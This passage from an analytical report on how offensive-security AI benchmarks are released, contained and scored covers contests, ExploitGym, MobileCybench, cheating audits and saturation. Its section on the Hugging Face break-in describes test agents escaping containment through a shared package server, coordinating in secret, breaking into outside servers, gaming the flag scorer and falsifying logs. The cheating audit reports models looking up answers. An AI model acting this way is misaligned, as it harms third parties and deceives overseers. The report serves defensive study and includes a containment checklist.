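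The maintainers of the open-source programs gained from the contest because DARPA arranged for the teams to report the 18 real weaknesses to them. Eleven repairs are a small return on $29.5 million in prizes, but DARPA was paying mainly for the systems, which it required the finalists to release as open source. Four of the seven were available on the day of the results. A small software project can now use them without paying a security company, though it must still pay to run the models. An attacker can also use them and leave out the part that repairs weaknesses.

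This is the best precedent for a target benchmark in security. It shows that an organiser can make repairs worth more than attacks and that strong teams will still enter. We cannot tell from contest results whether the released systems have since prevented more break-ins than they have helped to cause.

### Two tests that went wrong

Testers often look for weaknesses with a fuzzer, a program that feeds another program huge numbers of altered inputs until one makes it crash. In 2016 Brendan Dolan-Gavitt and his colleagues published a way to insert bugs into software automatically, so that researchers could compare fuzzers on programs with known bugs. One of their test sets, LAVA-M, consists of four small Linux tools with more than 2,000 inserted bugs. Each bug causes a crash only if four bytes of the input match a particular number, and a random guess has about one chance in 4.3 billion of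 matching it.

The two tools in the original study found only about 2% of the bugs. LAVA-M then became a standard way to show that a new fuzzer was better than the last, and researchers learned to beat it with fuzzers that detected which number the program compared the input with and copied that number into the input. In 2019 the REDQUEEN paper reported finding more than 100% of the listed bugs, which was possible because the official list had missed some.

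The trick was also useful on real software, where programs sometimes check for fixed numbers, and REDQUEEN found 65 new bugs there. But most real bugs look nothing like the inserted ones, so a high score on LAVA-M mainly showed that a fuzzer could get past one kind of obstacle. The inserted bugs all followed one pattern, which made them easy to produce in large numbers but also easy to find. TarantuBench's 10,000 generated web applications vary far more, but they could still have a milder version of this problem.

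FrontierMath failed in a different way. Epoch AI released this benchmark of very hard mathematics problems in November 2024 and kept nearly all of the problems private. A month later OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25% of them, while earlier models had solved about 2%. In January 2025 it became widely known that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark and had access to most of the problems and solutions, and a dispute followed. Epoch AI's contract had prevented it from disclosing this until around the time of the o3 announcement, and some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known.

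Epoch AI admitted that it should have pushed harder for the right to tell them. It said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems, and that it was preparing a held-out set of problems, kept private so that nobody could train on them. When Epoch AI tested the public version of o3 that April, the model solved about 10%. OpenAI had used a different version of the model and probably more computing power, so the gap between this score and OpenAI's first figure is not evidence of cheating. But outsiders had no way to check OpenAI's figure, and many stopped trusting it.

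This could have happened without any bad intentions on OpenAI's part. Hard tasks are expensive to make, AI companies have the money to fund them, and a company that pays for tasks will often want to see them. People who make security benchmarks face the same pressure.

### What separated success from failure

| Test | Answers hidden from contestants | Organiser independent of contestants | Task close to the real problem | Result |
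|---|---|---|---|---|
| RSA and DES challenges | Yes | Yes | Yes | Showed which keys were weak, though users often reacted slowly |
| NIST speech and search tests | Yes | Yes | Mostly | Steady progress |
| CASP | Yes | Yes | Yes | Largely solved its original problem |
| Cyber Grand Challenge | Yes | Yes | No | Worked as a demonstration |
| AI Cyber Challenge | Yes | Yes | Mostly | Real repairs and free tools |
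| LAVA-M | No | Yes | No | Rewarded one trick |
| FrontierMath at launch | Not from OpenAI | No | Partly | Lost trust in its first big result |

Every earlier test that succeeded had hidden answers and an independent organiser. A security benchmark could have both, but they cost money and rule out the simplest kind of release, in which the builder puts everything online and companies report their own scores. Realism is harder to get right, because it made the earlier tests more useful but makes an exploit benchmark more dangerous.

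The main reason not to rely too heavily on CASP, the most impressive case in the table, is that solving a protein task doesn't help anyone attack others. A team that predicts a shape correctly has learned something about biology, and if a rival copies the method, biologists get a second good program. But a method that solves an exploit task may also work against people who never entered the contest.

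The cryptography challenges and the AI Cyber Challenge produced methods that attackers could use. But users of weak keys could switch to stronger ones, and the AI Cyber Challenge paid its contestants to write patches. A benchmark that rewards only exploits includes no remedy, so its builder has to find one elsewhere or limit who gets the tasks.

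## Choosing what to release, what to withhold and how the test may be run

A builder who wants to limit who gets the tasks can still publish a good deal, because different parts of a benchmark help different people. A hospital's security staff may need only the scores, while somebody training a model needs the tasks and the grader.

### What each part gives away

| Part | What a defender gets | What an AI developer gets | What an attacker gets | What outsiders can't do without it |
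|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task descriptions | A picture of what models can attack | Ideas for practice tasks | Hints about which software to target | Judge whether the tasks are realistic |
| Vulnerable systems | A place to try out alarms and repairs | Half of a training environment | A safe place to rehearse | Rerun the test |
| Grader | A way to check reported weaknesses | The reward for training | Confirmation that an attack works | Check that the successes are real |
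| Reference exploits | Proof that a weakness is serious | Solved examples to imitate | Attacks that work wherever the fix is missing | Tell an unsolvable task from a hard one |
| Agents' logs | Examples of how AI intruders behave | Successful runs to train on and failures to correct | Methods, and sometimes new weaknesses | Tell a refusal or a broken tool from a lack of skill |
| Scaffold | A tool for testing their own systems | A starting point for a better agent | A ready-made attacking agent | Separate the model's skill from the scaffold's |
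| Scores | A sense of how urgent updates are | A ranking and a goal | Advice on which model to use | Learn anything from the test |

Withholding only the grader of an exploit benchmark achieves little, because anyone with the vulnerable system can put their own flag in it and check whether an attack retrieves the flag.

Reference exploits and logs are the most dangerous parts to publish, and people who only want to understand a score rarely need them. Logs can also contain weaknesses that nobody meant to include. When Wang and colleagues tested models on ExploitGym, Anthropic's Mythos Preview captured 226 flags, 157 of them through the intended weakness. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 captured 210, 120 of them through the intended weakness. Often the agent had found a more useful flaw close to the intended one. Some of these flaws may have been repaired long ago, but a benchmark builder who posts logs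 without checking them could publish a zero-day by accident.

A benchmark doesn't always need its own scaffold. Wang and colleagues tested each model with an ordinary, publicly available coding tool, such as Anthropic's Claude Code, so they had no special attacking agent to release or withhold.

### MobileCybench: everything except the working attacks

In *MOBILECYBENCH*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) state more clearly than most benchmark builders what they released and why. In their benchmark, published in September 2026, agents attack 13 open-source Android apps, either through a malicious app they write for the victim's phone or from outside with an ordinary user account.

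The grader consists of 495 probes, small programs that each check one security rule after an attack. One of the apps, Home Assistant, controls devices in the home and can unlock the front door when the owner's phone arrives. Only that app should be able to report where the phone is, so one probe checks whether the recorded location has changed. An agent broke this rule through a previously unreported weakness that is now public. A grader that checked only for known weaknesses would have missed it.

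Building and running the benchmark revealed 23 previously unreported weaknesses. The builders reported all of them, and by the time of the paper the apps' maintainers had confirmed 12 and repaired 7 of those 12. This left up to 16 that an attacker could still use.

The builders released the program that runs the test, all 13 app environments and all 495 probes. They also released five of the new weaknesses that were already public, each as a pair of vulnerable and repaired versions. They withheld the agents' exploits, the logs and the remaining weaknesses to avoid giving an attacker a working exploit against the tested versions. They will add the remaining weaknesses as fixes come out.

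If the logs are withheld, an outsider who sees only the final scores could mistake some refusals for a lack of skill. Claude Opus 5 refused to continue in 42.4% of its runs, even though Anthropic had approved the builders' access for security work. But 11 of the 66 runs in which a Claude model refused still counted as successes, because the agent had already saved a working attack or carried on anyway. Zhang and colleagues address the problem by publishing the refusal rates, which give readers most of what they need without releasing any attack code.

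The withheld exploits may also be easier to recreate than the builders' statement suggests. Anyone can run the same agents on the released environments, and the agents tend to find the same flaws. Three weaknesses account for 57 of the 124 successful runs, and no run lasted more than two hours. An attacker can use the probes to check whether an attack has worked, and the paper lists how many weaknesses the agents found in each app. Withholding the exploits therefore mainly gives maintainers more time, perhaps only a little.

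The apps and their source code were already public. The builders spent about 30 hours per app working out the rules and writing the probes, or roughly 390 hours for all 13. A capable attacker interested in one app would save about 30 hours, and might not need the probes at all. Maintainers can use the same probes to sort real reports from worthless ones. They badly need to, because bug-bounty platforms say submissions have more than doubled since early 2026. Releasing most of the benchmark therefore seems right. Holding back the environments of apps with unfixed weaknesses until the fixes came out would have been safer still, but it would have made the benchmark smaller for some months.

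### The older argument about disclosure

Security researchers have argued since the 1990s about what to release and what to withhold. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (Happe, Cito and Wachter, 2026) describes two positions. Supporters of full disclosure published weaknesses and tools openly, to force software makers to act and to let defenders know what they faced. Software makers and emergency response teams preferred to tell a maintainer privately and publish after a fix or a deadline, a practice now usually called coordinated disclosure.

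Both sides had reason to worry, since a company that hears of a problem privately may do nothing about it for years, while a public exploit helps attackers the same day. The deadline is a compromise. Wang and colleagues follow it for any new weaknesses found through ExploitGym, withholding the details until a fix is available or 90 days have passed.

Coordinated disclosure works well for single weaknesses, but it doesn't settle what to do with a whole benchmark. If a test shows that models can write browser exploits, no maintainer can remove that ability within 90 days. And since many organisations install fixes late, a benchmark of patched weaknesses can still contain attacks that work on thousands of machines.

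A benchmark's builder can get most of the benefit of full disclosure without publishing the most dangerous parts. The best argument for full disclosure is that publicity puts pressure on software makers, and in a benchmark that pressure comes mostly from the scores. If a headline reports that a model took full control of a browser engine in half the attempts, the browser's maker will worry whether or not the exploits are online.

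Broad legal restrictions on security tools have a poor record. In 2013 the countries in the Wassenaar Arrangement, an agreement on exports of weapons and sensitive technology, added software for breaking into computers to their list of controlled exports. Researchers and large software makers protested that the rule would hinder routine work, such as sharing details of software weaknesses across borders. The United States declined to apply the rule as written, and the member countries later narrowed it. A rule that treated all offensive benchmarks alike would probably cause similar problems, because it would treat a score the same way as a working exploit.

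Happe and colleagues would withhold a tool if it helps attackers much more than defenders. If a model can sabotage critical infrastructure, they think researchers should test it only in isolation and not publish it. That standard is sensible, but it is hard to apply to a benchmark as a whole and easier to apply to each part separately.

### Most papers on attacking agents stop at naming the risk

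Few researchers explain their choices as carefully as MobileCybench's builders did. *Recognition Without Mitigation* (Happe and Cito, 2026) examined 54 papers from 2023 to 2026 that introduce AI agents for breaking into computer systems.

| What the paper reported | Share of the 54 papers |
|---|---|
| Protecting the researchers' own lab or immediate target | 91% |
| Recognising that others could misuse the work | 57% |
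| Publishing the agent's code | 39% |
| Getting around a model's safeguards | 17% |
| Taking at least one concrete step against misuse | 15% |
| Withholding code or limiting access, for security reasons | 7% |

Of the 31 papers that recognised possible misuse, only seven took a concrete step, such as reporting a weakness, limiting access or giving defenders advice specific to AI attackers. If general advice such as hardening systems also counts, the overall share rises from 15% to 33%. None of the nine research teams that got around a model's safeguards said they had told the model's maker how they did it.

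These figures are based on what researchers wrote, which may differ from what they did. In another 43% of the papers, researchers didn't say whether the code was available, and some of them may have kept it private for safety. The audit also left out benchmarks, so it is only indirect evidence about them. But a benchmark's scaffold is often an agent of the kind the audit covered, and benchmark builders work in the same field with the same habits.

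Comparing the 91% with the 15% shows that researchers usually considered what the agent might do to their own machines, but seldom what a stranger might do with it. Some conferences now ask for more. From 2026, USENIX Security, a leading conference, requires authors to list either their safety measures or the risks they have left open. Happe and Cito doubt that such rules will close the gap, because a team can satisfy most of them with a well-written discussion. A plain list of what is public and what is withheld would be harder to fake.

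### Publishing the design and keeping the tasks private

In *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, Truong, Wang and colleagues propose publishing the design of AI tests of all kinds and keeping their content private. The design is the skill that a test is supposed to measure and the evidence that the score reflects it. The content is the tasks, the answers, the marking rules and the formula that turns results into a score.

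The main reason given for keeping test content private is contamination, which happens when a model has already seen the problems in training. In one cited case, GPT-4 solved ten out of ten older problems from a programming contest and none out of ten recent ones. For security benchmarks, a second reason is that the tasks can also help an attacker.

The SAT, the American college admission test, has been proposed as a model. The College Board, which runs it, keeps current questions secret but publishes detailed specifications and studies of how well the scores predict college grades. NIST, which has no product to sell, does much the same with face recognition. It tests companies' programs on photographs the companies have never seen, then publishes its methods and an analysis of the errors.

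Keeping content private also has drawbacks. Outsiders can't rerun the test, study particular failures or check that a company never saw the tasks. A private tester may also favour the companies that pay it. Privacy isn't guaranteed either, because an AI company's servers receive every task during the test and could store it. Truong and colleagues therefore want builders to keep replacing tasks, which costs money every year. Critics of secrecy would rather accept contamination and keep adding new public tasks, so that everyone has equal access. That is reasonable for a test of grammar or geography, but publishing new exploit tasks would provide a steady supply of practice material.

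The UK's AI Security Institute and the company Irregular both keep their tasks private, so how well they describe the design matters a great deal. The institute has published enough about its range "The Last Ones", including that it has no active defenders, for readers to judge what a success means. To match the SAT, the institute would also need to compare results on the range with results on defended networks. Irregular explains which kinds of attacker its scenarios represent, but it works closely with companies whose models it tests, so outsiders have more reason to want an independent check of its tasks.

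The university group with 300 exploit-writing tasks could publish the design, the scores and 20 sample tasks, and keep the other 280 tasks as a held-out set. A score near 50% would then have a standard error of 3.0 percentage points, compared with 2.9 for all 300 tasks, so the measurement would be almost as precise. A developer who keeps at most two successful runs per task would get 40 runs to train on instead of 600. This arrangement is less convenient for the group, which would have to run the test itself or decide who else may run it.

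### ExploitGym and its missing solutions

ExploitGym raises the same questions with more dangerous material. According to Decipher's *Inside ExploitGym* (2026), Nico Schiller had started on a prototype of the benchmark at a Max Planck institute in Germany when one of CyberGym's builders came to give a talk. The two teams discovered they were planning the same benchmark and began working together.

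This was a good outcome given the unilateralist's curse, because the two teams could discuss the plan before either published, but it depended on a chance visit. The project took about three months up to the paper, with researchers from several universities and help from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. This figure can help estimate how long a trailing company would need to replace the tasks, and it is well above the 1.2 months at which the university group's release broke even.

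Wang and colleagues took every vulnerability from public sources and included only those that the software's maintainers had already fixed. They packaged each task in containers with the source code and a description of the vulnerability so that others could repeat the test. Their paper doesn't list which files the public may download and on what terms, so readers can't compare the release with MobileCybench's part by part.

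Their reasons for building it are clearer. Defenders can use exploit-writing agents to find out which weaknesses are serious, and public debate about limiting such agents needs evidence. The paper acknowledges that a skilled attacker could complete an agent's half-finished exploit, and says that the tension between defensive and offensive uses needs a wider discussion than one paper can offer.

Not every task has a reference exploit, because exploits of this kind are extremely hard to write. Some of the Linux tasks came from a Google contest whose entrants had supplied full exploits. For those, the builders cut each exploit down to an input that only triggers the weakness and removed the details of the attack from the description. Without a complete answer key, there is none to leak or steal, but nobody knows which tasks are possible. OpenAI later reported that 198 of the 898 tasks had never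 been solved by any model, across many attempts.

### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026 OpenAI was using ExploitGym to test GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model that it never meant to release. It had switched off the safeguards that stop ordinary customers from using its models for attacks. Switching them off is normal in such a test, because safeguards hide what a model can do. When Wang and colleagues ran GPT-5.5 with OpenAI's filters on, the filters blocked the model before its first action in 88.2% of tasks, and it made no progress on the rest.

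The agents worked in isolated containers without direct internet access, but they could install software from a shared package server inside OpenAI. Some found that they could leave messages for one another on the server, and then that weaknesses in it let them reach the internet. There they found login credentials that Hugging Face users had accidentally exposed. They used these credentials and weaknesses in Hugging Face's own systems to run commands on 41 of its servers and copy four private code repositories.

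OpenAI had several warnings.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team notices an agent using a message board, and forbidden internet access, in other work |
| 27 June | An alert leads staff to an ExploitGym run, but those on call advise that it need not stop |
| 5 July | Staff discover that agents have taken control of the package server and shut it down |
| 7 July | Security tests resume after repairs |
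| 8 July | Agents reach the internet by a new route |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the break-in |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects it with its own agents |

OpenAI let three outside researchers examine the agents' messages and logs. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 had joined the attack. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt at the AI safety group Redwood Research. Cotra also surveyed specialists about benchmarks in 2023.

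Their report shows that the agents hardly needed to find solutions. Within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had worked out how the test generated its flags and could compute the right answer to any task. This corrects a common account of the motive. Decipher wrote, five days before the report came out, that the break-in happened "in an effort to solve the benchmark", and OpenAI's technical report describes agents that tried to cheat by finding the solutions online.

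The agents didn't know how their flags would be scored. They knew from the ExploitGym paper that a second AI system was supposed to check for the intended weakness, and they expected it to reject their computed flags. Hundreds of agents broke into Hugging Face, and Wijk and colleagues conclude that they did so mainly to learn how the scorer worked, because they hoped to find records of other ExploitGym runs there. OpenAI had never set up the second check, so the computed flags would have passed.

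This explanation rests on better evidence than the earlier one. The researchers had more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 1,300 logs that included the agents' written reasoning. However, OpenAI chose the period they could study and could remove confidential details, and the researchers relied on sometimes unreliable AI agents to read most of the material. The earlier account is partly right, since OpenAI's report shows that agents did copy private files belonging to CyberGym, but this copying was a smaller part of the effort.

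### Publishing the test and running it

Most of the responsibility for the break-in lies with how OpenAI ran the test. Its agents had begun to look for ways out in May, during training tasks unrelated to hacking. One had to fill in a spreadsheet from files it couldn't open, and another needed a protein database it couldn't reach. OpenAI also found that its training had sometimes rewarded models for getting around such obstacles. A different benchmark run in the same environment could easily have led to a break-in too.

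How a test is run also strongly affects what agents do. After the break-in, OpenAI measured how often models attacked the surrounding systems during ExploitGym. It found that the rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the models ran with the instructions and scaffold of its ordinary products. A tester has to switch off filters that block all exploit-writing, but can still instruct the models to stay within bounds.

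The benchmark contributed too. The 198 unsolved tasks make up 22% of ExploitGym but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as one that some model had solved. Some of these tasks may be very hard rather than impossible, and agents spend longer on hard tasks, which gives them more time to look for a way out. Still, Wijk and colleagues found that the agents who first tried to cheat usually had impossible tasks. Wang and colleagues had warned in their paper that some weaknesses might not be exploitable, but they could also have given agents an honest way to finish, such as reporting that a task seems impossible and explaining why.

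The builders' own precautions might not have prevented the escape either. When Wang and colleagues ran ExploitGym, they blocked all internet access except to a short list of sites with software packages and tools. OpenAI's package server served a similar purpose, and the escape happened through it. Precautions that were adequate for the models of early 2026 may fail with later ones, so builders should expect to revise a benchmark's safety instructions after publishing it.

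Keeping the marking rules secret may also do harm. Truong and colleagues would keep them private, which makes sense if the worry is that a company will tune its model to them. But the agents in July attacked other systems partly because they were unsure how the scorer would judge them. If they had known that it checked only the flag, they would probably have submitted the computed flags. This would have spoiled the scores, but the agents would have left Hugging Face alone. For tests of very capable agents, it seems better to state the marking rules openly and rely on private tasks and a secure scorer.

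People who host parts of a benchmark bear some of the responsibility. The agents attacked Hugging Face through a CyberGym application that somebody had put on a cloud service without a password. Anyone who puts a deliberately vulnerable system on the open internet gives attackers, human or AI, a base for attacking others.

Happe and colleagues observe that AI agents spread responsibility among users, model makers and toolmakers. Each may assume that another has taken care of safety. OpenAI has a large security staff and still failed to contain its agents. A small company that downloads the same benchmark and runs a strong model on it may have nobody watching. Builders therefore have good reason to give the hardest exploit tasks only to testers who can show how they will isolate them, a condition builders can't impose if anyone can download the tasks.

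After the attack on Hugging Face, its chief executive, Clem Delangue, said that AI safety "won't be solved by any single company working in secret" and that every defender needs broad access to AI (Axios, *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models*, 2026). He is right that openness helped here, since outsiders learned the agents' motive only because OpenAI gave independent researchers access to its logs. But his argument supports sharing defensive tools and information about incidents, so a benchmark builder can fully accept it and still withhold exploits and unsolved tasks from the public.

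### A release checklist

For the builder:

1. List every part of the benchmark and state whether it is public, available on request or withheld. Give the reason and the date or event that would change it.
2. Use weaknesses that maintainers have already repaired. Report new ones privately, and hold back the vulnerable environment as well as the exploit until a fix or deadline.
3. Keep solutions, logs and held-out tasks encrypted, with the key stored elsewhere, and record who has copies. A private folder on a sharing platform is only as safe as the platform, as the theft of the CyberGym files showed.
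4. Mark the tasks that have a known solution, and let an agent end a task by reporting that it seems impossible.
5. Make the program refuse to start until the tester has replaced any default secret used to generate flags. The agents in July could compute their flags because the test still used the default.

For whoever runs the test:

1. Install all the software first, then cut the network completely. Don't let agents share a server, even one that only supplies packages.
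2. Have a strong agent try to escape from the empty test environment before any real run, and repeat this for each new model.
3. Store the logs where the agents can't change them. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the logs they examined.
4. Keep vulnerable systems off the public internet, including old copies that nobody uses any more.
5. Name one person who can stop the test at any hour, and write down beforehand which alarms oblige that person to do so. An agent that contacts another agent or reaches any outside address should be on the list.

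## Recognising saturation and deciding what follows

Even a carefully released benchmark may stop being useful within two years. When Zhang and colleagues published Cybench in August 2024, they meant it to "remain relevant for years to come". By February 2026 Anthropic was calling it saturated. A builder should therefore decide before publishing how to recognise saturation and what to do when it happens.

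### How quickly models solved the tests

| Test | Date | Result for a leading model |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench (40 tasks) | August 2024 | 17.5% |
| | Autumn 2025 | 76.5%, with ten attempts per task |
| | February 2026 | Nearly 100% |
| CyberGym (1,507 tasks) | June 2025 | About 20% |
| | Autumn 2025 | 28.9%, spending at most $2 per task |
| | February 2026 | 74% |
| | April 2026 | 83.1% |
| | Later in 2026 | Above 90% |
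| The Last Ones (UK range) | April 2026 | 3 of 10 attempts |
| | May 2026 | 6 of 10 attempts |
| Cooling Tower (UK range) | May 2026 | 3 of 10 attempts |
| Zero Energy (UK range) | December 2026 | 12 of 12 attempts |

Most of the CyberGym figures come from *Graduating from CyberGym Level 1*, in which the security company depthfirst urges its industry to stop relying on the benchmark's standard version. The 74% is Epoch AI's figure for Claude Opus 4.6. The rows for each test are not strictly comparable because companies used different scaffolds and budgets, but those differences can't explain a rise from 20% to over 90%.

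The UK ranges lasted even less time. AISI had some warning that models were close to finishing "The Last Ones", its simulated company network, because it also counted the steps they completed. AISI reports that Mythos Preview completed 22 of the 32 steps on average and Opus 4.6, the next best model, completed 16. In May, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*, a newer version of Mythos Preview also finished "Cooling Tower", which imitates an industrial control system.

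AISI then built a harder range, Zero Energy, which imitates the office network of a firm that does sensitive commercial research. It has stronger security than "The Last Ones", and AISI did not plant a way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) announced on 1 December that both models, with their safeguards switched off, had solved it in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol had never solved it. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that the range took five months to build and was solved the first time AISI used it. AISI had expected it to remain unsolved "for a lot longer", according to Shanklin's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (2026).

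Twelve successes in a row are good evidence about this one network, because a model that succeeded only 78% of the time would manage that about once in twenty. The twelve successes are much weaker evidence about other networks, because Zero Energy is smaller than most company networks, has no cloud systems or real users, and has no security team watching for intruders. A configuration mistake also gave the models more internal access at the start than AISI intended.

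A solved range can still show differences in cost between models. KBY Technologies gives a median of $168 per solve for GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 for GPT-6 Astra, so an attacker with a fixed budget could afford about two and a half times as many attempts with the newer model. Once the success rate stops being informative, a builder who has recorded only success or failure has no cost data for comparing models.

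### Tests that still separate models

FrontierCyber, a private set of 226 challenges on real systems, is much further from saturation. Irregular, which built it, reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 86 challenges (38%) and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34 (15%). The gap is nearly six times its standard error, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. Neither model solved any challenges in Elite, the hardest of the four groups. Irregular does not appear to have published scores for the models released in November, so the best score may already be higher.

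ExploitGym also has room for higher scores. GPT-6 Astra scored 42.4% on it, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, and the specialised GPT-6 Cyber later reached 48.5%. The highest possible score depends on how many of the benchmark's 898 tasks can be solved.

### Where the real ceiling lies

A benchmark can be saturated well below 100%, because no model can solve a broken task except by luck or cheating. Epoch AI found that about 5% of CyberGym's descriptions are too vague to identify the intended weakness, so it treats 95% as the highest achievable score. It suspects the true ceiling is lower, because the instructions don't make clear that the agent must trigger the weakness described, and leading models could crash the program in at least 95% of tasks when any weakness counted. If so, Mythos Preview's score of 83.1% may already have been close to the limit.

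depthfirst found similar problems in its own research, such as descriptions that didn't match the official repair. It concludes that the difference between 90% and 95% may mostly reflect tuning to the benchmark. Xiaomi's scores of about 95% come from a version with some faulty tasks corrected, so they don't show that 95% is reachable on the original.

ExploitGym's builders told Epoch AI that 60–70% of the weaknesses probably allow an attacker to run code when the standard protections are off. Yet models had passed 78% of the tasks at least once, all but 198. Either the estimate was too low or some of those passes used a different weakness, which is quite possible because OpenAI had not set up the check for the intended weakness. GPT-6 Cyber's score of 48.5% is about 75% of the achievable maximum if that maximum is 65%, and about 62% if it is 78%.

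Deleting every task that no model has solved makes a benchmark look saturated automatically, because some model will have solved every task that remains. Builders have to check suspicious tasks individually. Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026) did something similar in *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, searching eight benchmarks of security questions for those on which most models disagreed with the official answer. An automated checker examined 998 of these questions and found the official answer wrong in only 238. Unsolved exploit tasks are probably a similar mixture of faulty tasks and hard ones.

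### How large a gap has to be

Suppose two models score *s*₁ and *s*₂ on the same *n* tasks. Treating the scores as independent, the standard error of the gap between them is

√( *s*₁(1 − *s*₁)/*n* + *s*₂(1 − *s*₂)/*n* )

Akhtar and colleagues treat two models as indistinguishable if the gap between their scores is less than 1.96 times the standard error of that gap. If one model scores 95% and another 85%, the threshold is 13 points on Cybench's 40 tasks but only about 2 points on CyberGym's 1,507. The ten-point lead is therefore enough to distinguish the models on CyberGym but not on Cybench. Comparing the models task by task can detect smaller differences, because both attempted the same tasks.

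When Akhtar and colleagues compared 60 benchmarks, they replaced the number of tasks, *n*, with its square root so that the largest benchmarks would not dominate. This treats 1,507 tasks as about 39, so a large benchmark looks saturated much sooner. Using the full number instead moved most benchmarks into a different saturation category but barely changed their order. A builder comparing two models on a single test should use the full number.

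Their results also give little reason to expect that keeping a benchmark private will make it last. Private benchmarks did not resist saturation noticeably better than public ones, though benchmarks with tasks chosen by experts did. Only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, so this evidence is weak, but Zero Energy was also private and models still solved it at once.

### Mistakes in the test itself

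A low score can also be misleading. In one of Berriche and colleagues' cases, the testing program stopped a model at its first line break, before it had given an answer. Fixing this raised the score by 85.9 percentage points. Such cases were extreme, and most choices in the testing program had much smaller effects on most models. But when the researchers tested ten models under the same rules, nine moved at least three places in the rankings on at least one benchmark. These were question-and-answer tests, where the program has to extract an answer from free text. An exploit test that checks for a flag avoids that problem, but its scores depend more on time, tools and money.

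For "The Last Ones", AISI limited each agent to 100 million tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. Mythos Preview was still making progress when it reached that limit, and AISI expected it to do better with more. If several models stop at about the same step, a tester should therefore raise the limit before deciding that progress has stalled. The published score understates what a model can do for an attacker who can use more tokens than the tester did.

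### How much cheating inflates scores

Cheating makes a benchmark look solved before it is. In *Every Model Cheats* (2026), Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues at the security company Dreadnode tested 22 models on the 23 Cybench tasks of medium difficulty. They gave the agents web access and checked every attempt for signs that the agent had looked for the answer instead of attacking the system. They ran each task under three conditions: no instruction about cheating, an ordinary instruction against it, and a stern one.

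| Instruction | Passes | Passes with cheating | Passes without cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 210 | 78 (37.1%) | 132 |
| Ordinary | 204 | 30 (14.7%) | 174 |
| Stern | 185 | 11 (5.9%) | 174 |

When given no warning against cheating, 21 of the 22 models cheated at least once. Their average score was 41.5%, but it fell to 26.1% when only honest passes counted. Earlier audits of Cybench found far less cheating. One found it in about 0.3% of all logs, and another in 3.4% of successful runs. Kouremetis and colleagues defined cheating more broadly and gave no warning in this condition, so their figure is closer to a worst case than to a typical rate. The rate would probably be lower in a test without internet access.

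The last column of the table matters most for judging saturation. Honest passes increased when the researchers told models not to cheat, so many models had cheated on tasks they could have solved. Claude Opus 4.8 is the clearest example. With no instruction, it passed 19 tasks, only 8 of them honestly, but it solved 20 honestly after the ordinary instruction. It solved 14 after the stern instruction, which suggests that results vary a good deal between single attempts. Subtracting the cheated passes from the run with no instruction would have put its score at 35%, when it could solve at least 87% of the tasks.

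Anthropic's description of Cybench as saturated relied on pass rates that nobody had audited in this way. In the Dreadnode tests, Opus 4.6 solved at most 17 of the 23 tasks honestly, with one attempt and half an hour for each. Anthropic may have allowed more time or blocked the web, so the two results don't conflict. But February 2026 should count as the earliest plausible date for saturation, and Opus 4.8's 20 honest solves that summer are firmer evidence of it.

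### A corrected score

Suppose a model passes 34 of a benchmark's 40 tasks, or 85%. The builder checks the six failures and finds that three of those tasks are broken, which leaves 37 that work. Suppose also that 15% of the passes, or about five, are invalid, which is close to the share Dreadnode found after the ordinary instruction.

The builder doesn't know how many of those five the model could have solved honestly, so the corrected score could be anywhere from 29 out of 37 (none of them) to 34 out of 37 (all five). The ranges below are 95% confidence intervals, calculated with Wilson's method, which avoids values above 100%.

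| Assumption | Score | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 34/40 = 85% | 71–93% |
| The model could have solved none of the five | 29/37 = 78% | 63–89% |
| The model could have solved all five | 34/37 = 92% | 79–97% |

The two corrections move the score in opposite directions, so the original 85% was a reasonable estimate, but the model might have a fifth of the benchmark left to solve or almost none. The easiest way to find out is to rerun the five disputed tasks with the shortcuts closed. If the model solves four of them, its score is 33 out of 37, or 89%, with an uncertainty range of 75–96%. That result would settle most of the doubt about cheating, but the range would still be wide because there are so few tasks. The builder could reasonably say that the model is near the benchmark's ceiling, but not that it is better than a rival that scored 80%.

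### What happened after models solved them

A solved benchmark could lead a company to restrict a model, defenders to repair software faster, somebody to build a harder test, or governments to take over the testing. All of these have happened to some extent in 2026, but a public benchmark was seldom the main reason.

Anthropic released Opus 4.6 to ordinary customers even though it regarded Cybench as saturated. Two months later, it restricted Mythos Preview on the day it announced the model. According to IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, Anthropic's Project Glasswing limited the model to a few large technology companies. AISI's results came out after that decision. OpenAI likewise relied on private evidence. Its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) cites internal tests and expert assessments for the conclusion that the company could not rule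 out critical cyber capabilities in Astra. OpenAI later limited access to GPT-6 Cyber too.

That is roughly what one would expect, because a saturated test can't show how much better the next model is. The next useful public score may therefore measure safeguards. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its jailbreak tests, which try to talk a model out of its restrictions, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Axios reports that Anthropic, Amazon, Google and Microsoft are working on a shared benchmark of how much harm a successful jailbreak could do.

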